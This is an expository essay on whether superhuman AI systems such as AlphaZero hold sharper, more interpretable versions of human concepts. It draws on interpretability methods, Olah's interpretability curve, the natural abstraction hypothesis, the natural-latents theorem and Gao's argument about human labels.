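# Are the concepts of superhuman AI systems sharper versions of human concepts, and are they easier to interpret?

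## What it means for a machine's concept to be a sharper version of a human one

Some AI systems outperform the best people in fields that people have studied for generations, including chess, Go, reading certain kinds of medical images and parts of mathematics. Most of these systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers adjusted in training rather than from rules that somebody wrote. Nobody chose the distinctions a network makes between cases, so researchers in interpretability, the study of what networks compute and why, have to find them afterwards. In a field like chess, they start by guessing that a program that beats every human player has the concepts players have long talked about, such as king safety, pawn structure and mobility, but in a more exact form.

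The guess combines two claims. The refinement claim is that superhuman systems in familiar domains work mainly with refined concepts, meaning machine concepts that agree with human ones on clear cases and predict the outcome better on unclear ones. The ease claim is that refined concepts are easier for a person to interpret than human concepts.

The claim that a network's concepts refine human ones and the claim that they are easy to interpret can each be true without the other. Suppose a network's concept of king safety matches the human one wherever players agree, but in the remaining positions its boundary depends on forty details of where the pieces stand. This concept refines the human one but isn't easy to interpret. Now suppose a network has five refined concepts, each simple enough for a club player to learn in an afternoon, but nearly all its strength comes from distinctions with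 no human counterpart. The ease claim is then true and the refinement claim false, and someone who understands those five concepts still knows very little about how the system plays.

*An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) distinguishes four standards for "superhuman": a machine may make smaller errors than people do on average, than the average of their answers does, than the best single person does, or than whoever is best on each question. Here, a superhuman system is one that outperforms the best human experts on a stated measure in a stated domain, which is close to the third standard.

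"Concept" is an even looser term. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a unit of knowledge that is useful for a task and free of irrelevant detail. For example, the concept of a beak helps people identify birds. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, adds that a concept may have no natural human description. From here on, "concept" therefore means a reusable distinction that helps with a task, whether a person holds it or a network encodes it.

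### How AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero work

Much of the evidence comes from two chess programs, AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which DeepMind built to learn chess, shogi and Go from the rules alone. Its network takes a board position and produces a policy, which gives a probability for each move, and a value, which estimates the result on a scale from −1 (loss) to +1 (win). A tree search uses both to explore lines of moves from the current position, favouring moves with a high probability, a high value and few visits so far. Its visit counts then give an improved set of move probabilities. AlphaZero trains by playing against itself and adjusting the network so that its value moves toward the actual result and its policy toward the search's probabilities.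 Training minimises (z − v)² − π·log p plus a penalty on large weights, where z is the result, v the value, π the search's probabilities and p the policy. As *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) explains, the search makes new games slightly better than the stored ones, and the new games replace older ones in the training data. After four hours of training, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the 2016 champion program, and the fully trained version lost none of 100 games to it. Elo ratings measure the strength of both human players and programs. On the usual formula, a lead of d points gives an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), counting a draw as half, so a 75-point lead is worth about 0.61 per game. (Schut and colleagues give 0.68, which corresponds to a lead of about 130.) Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program that uses the same approach. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level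 Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) notes that its modern models are transformers, the type of network behind language models.

### Reading a concept out of a network

Each layer of a neural network turns its input into a long list of numbers, called activations, and each position in the list belongs to one neuron. Researchers first tried to work out what individual neurons represent, but found that many of them respond to several unrelated things. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) adds that neurons' activations are seldom zero, so a neuron is rarely clearly off. Researchers have therefore turned to features, which are directions or units in the activations that respond to one kind of input.

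One way to find a direction is to label a set of positions "king safe" or "king unsafe" and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the labels from the activations. If the probe is linear, its weights form a direction that represents the concept, called a concept vector. Schut and colleagues use a related method, looking for a vector with few non-zero entries whose product with the activations is higher for every position that has the concept than for every position that lacks it. They then check how often the same inequality holds on held-out positions.

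A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not whether the network uses it. To test that, Barez and colleagues ask for an intervention. Turning a feature up or down should change the behaviour that goes with the concept. The method also has a bias that matters for the refinement claim. A probe trained on human judgements of king safety is fitted to the direction that best reproduces those judgements, including their mistakes. If the network holds a better version of the concept somewhere else, nothing in the training directs the probe to it.

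Sparse dictionaries don't need labels. A dictionary is a learned set of features, only a few of them active at once, that reconstructs what a network computes. A transcoder is a dictionary that approximates one block of the network. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) defines it in two steps. The transcoder first computes z = ReLU(W_enc·x + b_enc) from the block's input x, where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and each entry of z is the activation of one feature. It then computes W_dec·z + b_dec as its estimate of the block's output. Training balances accuracy against sparsity, so the transcoder uses only a few features for each input out of a very large set; those in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* have 163,840 features each. A sparse autoencoder works the same way, except that it reconstructs its input activations.

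People still describe features in human terms, though. Someone has to look at the inputs that activate a feature and say what they have in common, so features with an obvious common theme get names and the others tend to get skipped. Barez and colleagues even reserve the word "feature" for representations that correspond to a human-interpretable concept, and they concede that work on concepts without a human counterpart remains "underexplored". Because of this selection, a catalogue full of familiar names is weaker evidence than it seems that machine concepts are sharper versions of human ones.

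### A test for refinement

The refinement claim needs a test that it could fail. The one below is a working definition; no published source contains it as a whole, although its last condition has a source. Let H be a human judgement, M a variable that someone reads from the machine, and Y the outcome that both ought to help predict. M refines H if:

- M matches H on clear cases, the ones on which competent people agree with each other;
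- M predicts Y better than H does;
- H adds little to the prediction of Y for someone who already knows M.

Y must be something that isn't defined by human judgement, such as the result of a chess game or a biopsy. Whether a sentence sounds sad is defined by human judgement, and Cunningham points out that in such cases no machine can do better than human judgement in any strong sense. For these concepts, there is no independent fact that could make the refinement claim true.

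The condition about what H still adds comes from *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023), which examines whether experts contribute anything that an algorithm using the available data could not. Comparing their accuracy does not answer this question. In the paper's toy case, the outcome is the sum of two quantities, X and U, plus noise. The algorithm is given only X and estimates it precisely. The expert sees both but registers only whether each is positive or negative, so the expert can easily be less accurate overall and still have information about U that is unavailable to the algorithm. Similarly, the paper reports that emergency physicians deciding whether to admit patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding used information that a standard risk score lacked, even though the score was arguably more accurate than the physicians.

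Their procedure pairs patients whose recorded data are nearly alike, swaps the physicians' decisions within randomly chosen pairs, and repeats this many times. If the real decisions fit the outcomes better than almost all of the shuffled ones, the physicians were using something outside the data. Alur and colleagues allow a particular algorithm's prediction to replace the data, and using M as the replacement gives the condition above. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) extends the idea to whole classes of models. It sorts the cases into groups within which no model in the class can distinguish good outcomes from bad, then tests whether human judgement and outcome still vary together inside a group.

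An invented example with 1,000 chess positions illustrates the conditions. For each position, strong players judge whether White's king is unsafe, a variable in a network is either "yes" or "no", and the outcome is whether White goes on to lose. The players call the king unsafe in 400 positions, of which White loses 240. White also loses 180 of the other 600. The variable is "yes" in 250 of the players' 400 positions, of which White loses 200, and in 100 of the other 600, of which White loses 75.

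| Who calls the king unsafe | Positions | White loses | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players and machine | 250 | 200 | 80% |
| Players only | 150 | 40 | 27% |
| Machine only | 100 | 75 | 75% |
| Neither | 500 | 105 | 21% |

The human label predicts the result correctly in 66% of positions and the machine's label in 78%. The human label adds little once the machine's is known. When the machine flags a position, White loses 80% of the time if the players also call it unsafe and 75% if they don't. When the machine doesn't flag it, the figures are 27% and 21%. These differences of five or six percentage points are too small to change any yes-or-no forecast. The machine's label adds much more to the human one. Among positions that the players call unsafe, White loses 80% of the time if the machine flags the position and 27% if it doesn't.

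However, the two labels agree on only 75% of positions. Some of this agreement arises because both labels track the result; two labels with these same success rates and nothing else in common would still agree about 61% of the time. The overlap is therefore real but modest. Whether the machine has a sharper version of the human concept or a different concept depends on where the 250 disagreements fall. Suppose the players are unanimous about 500 of the positions and divided on the rest. If all the disagreements fall among the disputed positions, the machine has settled cases that people could not, and it is fair to call its concept sharper. If they are spread evenly, the machine contradicts a unanimous panel 125 times and is probably measuring something else that often accompanies an unsafe king. The table would be the same in both cases, so it can't distinguish them without information about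 how sure the players were.

An estimate of who will win can also look like a sharper concept of king safety. White lost 75 of the 100 positions that only the machine flagged, but perhaps White was a rook down in most of them. A good estimate of the result, such as the network's own value output, will predict results better than nearly any single human chess concept, and the human concept will add little to it. Only the clear cases distinguish such an estimate from a concept of king safety. If White's king is tucked behind its pawns but White has already lost the queen, the king is safe and the game is lost, yet a value estimate would still flag the position. In a sample without such positions, anything that predicts the result will look like refined king safety.

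### Shared, refined, recombined and machine-only concepts

Been Kim, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, draws human and machine knowledge as two overlapping circles, H and M (here sets, rather than the single variables used in the test). In her talk *Alignment and Interpretability* (Kim, 2023), she says that AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol came from the region that belongs to M alone. The move surprised both the commentators and Lee. Kim complains that the field spent years acting as if the two circles coincided. She cites methods that colour in the pixels "responsible" for a network's decision, which gave nearly indistinguishable pictures for a trained network and for one whose weights the researchers had scrambled.

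The picture is useful, but it has no obvious place for a refined concept. The overlap holds shared concepts, such as whether a side still has its queen, which are the same for people and networks. A refined concept of king safety seems to belong there too, but on closer inspection it differs from the human one. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, suspect that this is normal, and that even concepts that seem shared would turn out to differ if anyone checked carefully. Even if their prediction is right, a mismatch alone would not support the claim that the machine's concept is a refinement. The machine's version would also have to predict the outcome better.

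Concepts that only the machine has are of two kinds. A recombined concept consists of human concepts that the machine weights or combines in a way people do not. For example, it might count mobility for more than a pawn in one kind of closed position. A machine-only concept is a useful distinction that matches no human concept and no simple combination of them. Schut and colleagues deliberately group new ways of reasoning over existing knowledge together with new knowledge, which suited their aim of finding things to teach. Testing the claim that machine concepts refine human ones requires separating the two. The natural way is to try to rebuild the machine variable from a list of human ones and check whether the part left over still predicts the outcome. How much this proves depends on what counts as a simple combination, because players have words for a knight on f5 and a pawn on g7, and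 a long enough formula in such terms will reproduce any chess concept.

Sorting concepts one at a time may be too simple. *Concept frustration* (2026) describes machine-derived concepts that make known concepts relate to each other in ways that contradict people's expectations. It reports that adding such a concept to a model's vocabulary reorganises how the model represents the known ones. A single machine-only concept could therefore change what counts as the refined version of related concepts.

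### Easy in what sense, and compared with what

"Easy to interpret" has at least four meanings, and a concept can be easy in one and hopeless in another.

A concept is *easy to locate* if a researcher can find it in the model's activations. Machine concepts are almost automatically easier to locate than human ones, because researchers can inspect activations directly. But Barez and colleagues warn that a direction that steers a model's behaviour may be only one of several places where the model represents the concept.

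The criterion *easy to state in words* favours human concepts just as heavily, because we already have words for them. Hewitt and colleagues grant that any machine concept may have a natural-language description, but they note that it could be long and cumbersome, like having to describe a house each time instead of saying "house".

A machine's concept is *easy to predict* if a person can say what value it will take in a new case. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes measuring understanding this way, for example by showing someone a new board position and checking whether they can tell if "superhuman chess concept 23" applies.

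*Easy to learn and apply* is a stricter criterion, because the person must also play better after learning the concept. Schut's team later tested this with four grandmasters. A concept can fail this criterion even when people can put it into words. Kim says that Go players can perhaps explain move 37 in hindsight with pages of detail, but still do not know how to generalise it.

The claim that superhuman systems' concepts are easier to interpret is also a comparison, and whether it holds depends on what they are compared with. One option is human concepts as people hold them, which are noisy and partly tacit, since players disagree with each other and often cannot say what they are responding to. A second is human concepts as a network encodes them, such as the direction that a probe finds for ordinary king safety. A third is the blurred concepts of weaker models. Evan Hubinger's post *Chris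 Olah’s views on AGI safety* reports a conjecture about these weaker models by Olah, an interpretability researcher, that models with too little capacity fall back on confused concepts. Evidence that strong networks are easier to read than weak ones would support the claim when the comparison is with weaker models. It would not show whether a refined concept of king safety is easier to grasp than the one in a chess manual.

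The best reason to believe that sharper concepts are easier to interpret is that a network variable has the same value for the same board every time, so an explanation of it doesn't have to account for inconsistency. The best reason to doubt it is that a concept whose boundary follows the outcome more closely may take far more words or examples to convey. People's concepts are blurred partly because short rules are easier to remember.

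### Where superhuman performance comes from

A system can pass the best humans by several routes, and only some of them involve refined concepts.

The simplest way for a machine to surpass people is to compute more. The 2016 version of Stockfish scored each chess position as a weighted sum of features that experts had crafted by hand, such as king safety, and it searched 70 million positions a second. Chess programs of this kind already played better than the best humans while using concepts that people had given them, so superhuman play does not require superhuman concepts. When a system becomes superhuman through more computation, we should expect it to share human concepts.

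"Statistically sharper" most naturally suggests less noisy. People's answers differ from one another, and the same person's answers vary too. The average of many answers has a smaller error than the individual answers do on average. Cunningham lists this first among five ways a machine that only imitates people could surpass them. An average of many players' verdicts on king safety could well pass the refinement test against a single player's verdict, because it would match that verdict on clear cases and predict better, and adding the single verdict would improve its predictions little. Noise reduction should therefore produce refined versions of human concepts, though of a fairly unexciting kind.

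Research going back to the 1950s, which Cunningham cites, found that simple linear regression beat experts at clinical judgements that rest on a small number of cues. The regression used cues people already knew and only weighted them better, so we should expect the resulting concept to be a new combination of those cues.

If a model discovers new knowledge, we should expect it to have machine-only concepts. Cunningham imagines a model trained on astronomical observations that detects a cycle no astronomer has noticed, though when he wrote he knew of no clear-cut real case in a language model. His list also includes pooling what different specialists know, filling the gaps between their knowledge, and using tacit knowledge, which consists of distinctions people make reliably but cannot state. A network that learned such a distinction from human judgements would share an unnamed concept with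 people, and a researcher could easily mistake it for a machine-only one.

AlphaZero never saw a human game, so whatever it has in common with people can't come from imitation. Other sources remain possible, and they act together. AlphaZero searched about 80,000 positions a second against Stockfish's 70 million, so its network must contribute much more per position, but Silver and colleagues also found that it grew stronger with more time to search. Its rating therefore reflects both the network and the search, while a probe or a dictionary analyzes only the network.

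## Theoretical arguments for and against convergence on human concepts

If AlphaZero shares concepts with human players, the obvious explanation is that they learned the same game, and some distinctions may be so useful for predicting games that every good learner ends up with them. Researchers have debated this kind of convergence in general, mostly thinking of image classifiers, gases and trees. Their arguments help clarify what we must assume to claim that superhuman systems have sharper versions of human concepts.

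### Olah's curve

In 2019 Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, wrote *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* after long discussions with Olah. It includes a curve that Olah liked to use, which relates a model's strength to how interpretable it is. The curve starts high because very simple models are readable. A linear regression, for example, has one coefficient for each input. The curve then falls, because models of middling strength have too little capacity and rely on confused concepts. With more capacity the concepts become crisp, and the curve rises until models reach about human level. After that it falls again, because the concepts, though still crisp, have less and less in common with the ones people use. Olah expected them to become "quite alien".

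Hubinger warned that the post was his own interpretation of Olah's views, but Olah replied that it described them fairly accurately. The curve is a sketch of what Olah expected and is not based on measurements. The post's evidence is Olah's experience that stronger models tend to have clearer concepts, and its one example is that InceptionV1 is easier to interpret than AlexNet. Both networks classify photographs, and InceptionV1, which appeared two years after AlexNet, makes fewer errors.

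The rising part of the curve fits the refinement and ease claims well, but it ends at about human level, and the claims are about superhuman systems. If Olah is right, a network slightly better than the best people might still work mainly with refined human concepts, but a far better one would not.

A commenter on *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* asked Olah where AlphaGo Zero, the version of DeepMind's Go program that learned without human games, would lie on the curve. Olah called his answer "wild speculation" because he had not been able to examine the network. He thought it must have abstractions that human Go players lack. But he thought ordinary image classifiers also have abstractions that people lack, and he had learned a lot from them about telling dog breeds apart. He hoped that people could understand AlphaGo Zero's abstractions with effort. He pictured the concepts on the downward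 slope as extremely useful to anyone who can absorb them, but as taking more and more work to absorb.

"Alien" is then a matter of degree, and it depends on whose concepts are the standard. A dog breeder would probably have recognised many of the features that were new to Olah.

Hubinger doubted the final decline in interpretability. He suggested that it appears only because the curve assumes an unaided human overseer, and that with an "amplified" overseer, roughly a person helped by AI systems, interpretability might keep rising or level off at a high level. This may be enough for safety checks, which depend on somebody competent having examined the network. It gives much less support to the claim that superhuman concepts are easier to interpret. If a chess player needs AI assistants to follow a concept of king safety, that concept is harder for the player than the one in a chess manual,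 and the player may only see the assistants' simplified account of it.

The reasoning behind the curve has four premises:

- Weak models use confused concepts because they lack capacity, and stronger ones have crisper concepts.
- On the way from weak to superhuman, a model passes through the concepts people use.
- Researchers can recover a crisp concept from a network fairly easily.
- Past human level there are better concepts to be had, and strong models find them.

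### Capacity and crispness

Daniel Filan, another AI safety researcher, later reviewed *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* in a comment on the post and found the evidence for crisper concepts thin. He accepts that stronger image classifiers appear to use concepts closer to human ones, but argues that it is hard to reason about such a concept with any confidence without knowing how the network builds it. He also points to a common technique in which researchers search for the image that activates a neuron most strongly. If the search covers a wide enough range of images, the results are bizarre and don't look like anything. If a neuron responds to photographs of dogs but responds even more to a pattern that no person would call a dog, it matches the human concept only on the sort of pictures people take.

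InceptionV1 and AlexNet differ in design as well as in strength, so comparing the two can't show that extra capacity made the concepts clearer. Testing that requires comparing many models, which researchers have since done.

### More than one way up

The claim that superhuman concepts are sharper versions of human ones depends most on the premise that a model passes through human concepts as it improves. That premise would hold if concepts lay on a single line from crude to human to superhuman, but a commenter in a related online discussion objected that abstractions take many bits to describe and so differ from each other in a great many ways. A model that predicts as well as people do needs concepts that are as useful as human ones, but they can be quite different. For example, small networks trained on a form of addition use trigonometric functions where a person would carry digits.

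The same commenter suggested constructing such alternatives by making the boundary of a superhuman concept slightly less accurate, as if "bird" excluded ostriches and included the platypus. With the right amount of error, the result is about as useful as the human concept without resembling it. The reply was that a learner can't arrive at a concept this way. If people lack the better concept because they don't have enough data or computation, a model at human level probably lacks it for the same reason, so it can't start from that concept. This answers the proposed construction but not the point about dimensions, because a learner could still reach an unfamiliar concept directly.

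The stronger reply is that some concepts reflect structure in the world. Trees form a cluster of similar things, and aliens who paid attention to the Earth would notice it. The objector accepted this for trees but not for betrayal, which depends on how human minds work. Defenders answered that a system that has to deal with people will need a concept of betrayal too. Chess has examples of both kinds of concept. Whether a file is free of pawns matters for any player because of the rules of the game. Whether a trap is *hard to see* depends on the players' eyesight and habits, and AlphaZero trained only against itself, so its training gave it no reason to learn what people tend to overlook.

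Image classifiers give some support to each side. Their simplest features, such as detectors for edges, curves and colours, look familiar, but the more complex ones are often strange. Defenders of convergence say the strange ones are bad concepts that work only because the standard image collections are narrow. The objector proposed testing this by comparing the networks with small children, who are also worse than adults at the task. If the networks' concepts are merely worse than adults', they should resemble children's. If the networks fail in ways that children do not, and succeed where children fail, then different sets of concepts exist at the same level of skill.

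The dimensionality objection shows that playing as well as a grandmaster is no evidence of thinking with a grandmaster's concepts, so researchers have to examine a system's internals to find out which concepts it uses. None of these arguments shows that superhuman systems avoid human concepts. It also matters how many concepts are shared. If a third of a network's concepts were subhuman, a third human and a third superhuman, people could interpret the human third and still fail to follow the system as a whole.

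### Easy to have, hard to recover

Filan also objects that a concept can be simple for whoever has it and still be very hard to find from outside. People easily understand their own concepts, yet neuroscientists can't recover those concepts in detail from the wiring and chemistry of the brain. Similarly, a network could use only ideas from a beginner's chess book, and researchers could still be unable to find those ideas inside it.

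Networks are far easier to study than brains, but Filan saw little reason for confidence in the example of Go. By the time of his review, open-source programs stronger than AlphaGo had been available for a couple of years. Players had changed their minds about corner openings after watching the programs' moves, and they used the programs' estimates of who was winning to review their games. But Filan knew of no new Go knowledge that had come from looking at the networks' internals. He also did not know of anyone who had checked whether the programs had learned the mathematical theory of the late endgame, the one part of Go that mathematicians have worked out satisfactorily. The endgame would be a good place to look because researchers would know exactly what the correct concept is.

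A network can meet Olah's standard for "interpretable" and still take a great deal of work to understand. He believed that researchers could in principle turn a network back into code that people understand, but that the code might be as large as the entire Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Gabriel Goh, who worked on Olah's team at OpenAI, explained that such code should be able to replace the network with no loss of accuracy. Filan noted that the team's published work had involved inspecting neurons and weights by hand, and he did not expect this to scale. Even if it does scale, a programmer who can understand any given page of the Linux kernel would hardly call the whole kernel easy to understand. Olah could therefore be right that superhuman networks are interpretable in his sense, even if they are not easy to interpret.

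### Where there is room for better concepts

Whether concepts turn alien beyond human level may depend on the kind of concept. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* applies Olah's curve to several kinds separately. It argues that the final decline is doubtful for perceptual concepts such as "dog" or "chair". People haven't come up with new ways to recognise dogs, and once a system reliably picks them out by the features people use, there may be no better features to move on to. The essay argues that alien versions of theoretical concepts are very likely, because people keep replacing their own. Physicists today, for example, describe matter quite differently from the ancient Greeks.

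The essay puts chess in a third category, concepts people invent for a particular purpose, and argues that different minds are under less pressure to converge on these. This seems right about "pawn", which nobody would think of without the game, but AlphaZero is given the pawn along with the rules. King safety, by contrast, is a summary that helps to predict what happens under those rules, and players could replace it with a better summary, as physicists have replaced theirs. By the essay's own reasoning, superhuman chess concepts should then be among the most likely to become alien.

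The need to limit computation could slow or speed the adoption of more advanced concepts. The essay gives the example of a cannonball's flight, which nobody would calculate with quantum mechanics even though it is the more accurate theory. But an advanced concept sometimes reduces the computation a problem takes, as when a mathematician recognises a new problem as a case of a structure that others have already solved. A chess network has a fixed amount of computation for each position, so it may do better with a rough concept where the exact one takes a lot of computation, and with an unfamiliar one where that saves computation.

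### The natural abstraction hypothesis

In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth divided his hypothesis into three claims. *Abstractability* is the claim that, for most physical systems, a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system itself holds all the information relevant "far away". *Human-compatibility* is the claim that these summaries are the abstractions people use in everyday thought and language. *Convergence* is the claim that a wide variety of minds and learning systems arrive at approximately the same summaries.

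Wentworth's standard example is a gas in a box, which he describes again in an update on his research programme, *The Plan* (2025). Each collision between molecules multiplies any uncertainty about their velocities, so an observer who is even slightly unsure of the starting state soon loses track of every molecule. The observer can keep track only of what the gas conserves, which is its total energy, the number of molecules and the volume. After a short time, these three numbers are all that anyone can use to predict the gas. He stresses that this is a fact about gases and would hold equally for a person, an alien or a superintelligence.

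This argument works well for gases, but chess is not much like a gas, because nothing in its rules makes small details stop mattering. Whether a pawn stands on a3 or a2 can decide an endgame forty moves later, and in that case any summary that omits the pawn's exact square loses relevant information. Concepts such as pawn structure and mobility are still useful summaries of a position, but they also leave out information that matters. When every summary does so, two learners can reasonably leave out different information.

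The other two claims also have problems. A commenter on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* pointed out that learning algorithms have biases that people don't share. Deep networks are less likely than people to treat nearly identical inputs alike, which is why a change to an image too small for a person to see can change a network's answer. A reader of *The Plan* doubted that an AI would naturally learn concepts such as love and humour, which depend on the kind of mind people have. A few such exceptions wouldn't refute the hypothesis, since Wentworth claims only that *most* human concepts work this way, but they do make it hard to say what would refute it.

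Even a natural summary may be too much for a person to take in. The DNA that the oaks in a forest share is a natural abstraction in Wentworth's sense, because it recurs in every tree and a sample from one tree is informative about the rest, but nobody can hold it in mind. Another reader of *The Plan* made a similar point about the freezing point of methanol, −98 °C. There is no intuitive explanation of why it is −98 and not −96, because too many interactions between molecules contribute. People can understand the code of a simulation that produces the number, but this doesn't give them a reason for the number. A third reader thought that rules of thumb might explain why it is −98 and not −108. If so, a rough answer has a short explanation and an exact one does not, which contradicts the claim that sharper concepts are easier to interpret.

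### Natural latents

A theorem now supports part of the hypothesis. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who have each learned a probabilistic model of the same piece of the world. Each model contains observables, which both agents can see, and latents, which are unseen variables that explain the observables. Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to everything they might observe, but their latents may be completely different. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew the value of his could work out the value of hers.

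The answer rests on two conditions. Split the observables into two parts, X₁ and X₂.

- **Mediation.** A latent Λ mediates between the parts if they are independent once Λ is known: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ). Whatever the parts have to do with each other goes through Λ.
- **Redundancy.** A latent Λ′ is redundant if each part is enough to fix it without the other: Λ′ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). In a photograph of a red bicycle, any small patch of the frame gives away the colour.

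A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is an example, at least approximately. Any reasonably large chunk of the gas gives the same reading, and the details of one chunk don't help someone who already knows the temperature predict the details of a distant chunk.

The main result is that a mediating latent always determines a redundant one. Suppose Λ mediates and Λ′ is redundant. When Λ is held at some value, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too, since each depends on only one part. But both are equal to Λ′, and two quantities that are always equal can be independent only if neither varies. Λ′ therefore has only one possible value for each value of Λ.

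In an example from Wentworth and Lorell, Carol has a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. She flips it in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether heads or tails came up more often in each. The bias mediates between the two batches exactly, because for someone who knows it, the first batch is no help in predicting the second. The majority is nearly redundant, because both batches almost always have the same one unless the bias is close to one half. Wentworth and Lorell measure uncertainty in bits, where the outcome of one fair flip is worth one bit. Someone who has seen only the second batch has an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. The average is this low because a batch narrows the bias to within roughly 0.03 either way, so only biases between 0.47 and 0.53, about 6% of the range, leave the majority in serious doubt.

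When the conditions hold only approximately, the uncertainty about Λ′ for someone who knows Λ is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. For Carol's coin, the bound is 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Calculating the uncertainty directly gives about 0.04 bits, so the bound holds but is loose.

The majority is not a natural latent, because it doesn't mediate between the batches. A first batch with 550 heads and one with 950 heads have the same majority, but we would expect very different second batches from them. Someone who knows the bias can nearly always work out the majority, but not the other way around. The bias refines the majority as a sharper concept should, because it agrees with the majority on clear cases and predicts the second batch better. Once the bias is known, the first batch's majority adds nothing to that prediction, and mediation is the exact form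 of this condition.

Bob's latent must mediate between X₁ and X₂, so if Alice's is natural, his determines hers, which allows translation between them. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that no weaker condition on Alice's latent would guarantee this. Bob could use all of X₁ as his latent, since it trivially mediates between itself and X₂, or he could use X₂. For Alice's latent to be a function of whatever Bob picks, X₁ and X₂ must each be enough to determine it, which is the redundancy condition.

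They also suggest why real systems might converge on natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates, so a system that can only pass on limited information would tend to compute it. It is also the largest redundant variable, which makes it useful to a system that can't rely on any single input. Both suggestions are plausible, but neither is part of the theorem.

### The theorem applied to chess

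Suppose Alice is a strong chess player and Bob is a superhuman network. The theorem assumes that they make the same predictions, but they don't. If the player could predict results as well as the network, the network would have much less of an advantage.

Alice and Bob have to agree only about the chosen observables, so one could apply the theorem just to matters on which people and the network agree, such as positions that are obviously lost. This would establish at most that they share a concept, because a refined concept, by definition, does better on unclear cases, and the network can't improve on a player's predictions where the two already agree on all of them.

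Part of the result holds without the assumption. The proof that a mediating latent determines a redundant one requires only one set of probabilities, which can be the true ones. If, under the true probabilities, people can infer a concept from either of two parts of a game alone, and the network's variables mediate between those parts, then those variables determine the human concept, even if people's other predictions are poor. In the example of Carol's coin, someone who tracks only the majority predicts the second batch badly, but anyone who knows the bias can usually tell what the majority is.

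Many human chess concepts are not redundant. Suppose that Black's king is on g8, the g7 pawn is gone, and a white bishop on b2 is aimed at g7 along the open diagonal. The king is in danger because of the bishop and the missing pawn together. Someone who could see only the left half of the board would know about the bishop, someone who could see only the right half would know about the pawn, and neither could tell that the king was unsafe. Splitting the game by time instead works better for some concepts. Two positions five moves apart will usually have the same doubled pawns, and if White has a queen in one, White probably has it in the other. But king safety can change with a single exchange. The theorem is therefore most useful for features of the board that change slowly, and people and machines were already unlikely to disagree about those.

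Full translation also requires the human latent to mediate, which here means accounting for everything that connects a game's present to its future. No single chess concept comes close, because that connection depends on the whole board. All of a player's concepts together might mediate, but a player with such a complete set would not need a stronger program.

When the theorem guarantees that Alice's latent is a function of Bob's, it doesn't limit how complicated that function is, and this matters more for the claim that superhuman concepts are easier to interpret. The proof relies on Bob being free to use all of X₁ as his latent, which in chess would mean a network that just stores the board. King safety is a function of the stored board, so the guarantee holds even though the network has done nothing toward computing king safety. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* presents natural latents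 as a bridge between the internals of a network and those of a person's model. This is fair for information, because if both have natural latents over the same observables, each latent determines the other. But an interpretability researcher has to deal with how the network represents that information, and Wentworth acknowledges in *The Plan* that the theory is much less informative about representation than about what information a system must pass along.

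The mathematics also has a gap. The redundancy condition is strict, since each part must determine the latent's value almost completely. Many natural candidates satisfy only a looser version, in which each part carries the same information about the latent without determining its value. The exact bias of a coin is one example, because no finite number of flips determines it. Wentworth and Lorell once believed they had proved that a strict latent exists wherever a looser one does. In an update to the forum version of *Natural Latents*, they report that the proof had a fatal flaw and that the problem is still open.

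### Labels that fit two concepts

Even if a network contains a sharper version of a human concept, researchers still have to find it, and they usually start from examples that people have labelled. In *[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions*, the AI researcher Leo Gao argues that such labels can lead them to a different concept.

Gao imagines a system that predicts what a camera will record, in a world that includes a person who looks at objects and decides whether they are trees. To predict the person, the system needs a model of how the person decides, including their mistakes. If a fake tree is good enough to fool the person, it counts as a tree in this model. The system may also have a concept of real trees for its other predictions, such as whether the object will drop leaves in autumn. It would then have both "is a tree" and "looks like a tree to people", and the two need not be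 stored together or work the same way.

Suppose people label 1,000 objects, 20 of which are papier-mâché trees that fool everybody. "Looks like a tree to people" matches all 1,000 labels and "is a tree" matches 980, so a probe trained on the labels will favour the first concept. Correcting the labels helps only with the fakes that somebody has detected. More labels of the same kind make this problem worse, because they add evidence for "looks like a tree to people".

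Gao thinks that asking for the real thing in words doesn't get around this, because the system still has to work out what the words refer to. He compares the situation to a person in a room with a computer that predicts the camera's images by simulating every molecule. The person may understand that you want to know what is "actually" going on, but they still have to extract it from the simulation, which is the hard part. A system whose training never required this translation may not be able to do it.

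"Actually a tree" may not even be well defined. Gao tries to define it as the verdict people would reach if they kept studying and correcting themselves in ways they approve of, but he notes that this process might never settle, or might settle on something wrong. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* describes a related difficulty called the Pointers Problem, which is that people care about variables in their own models of the world, such as trees, rather than the states of particles. A machine with a better account of the particles therefore doesn't necessarily have the concept that people meant.

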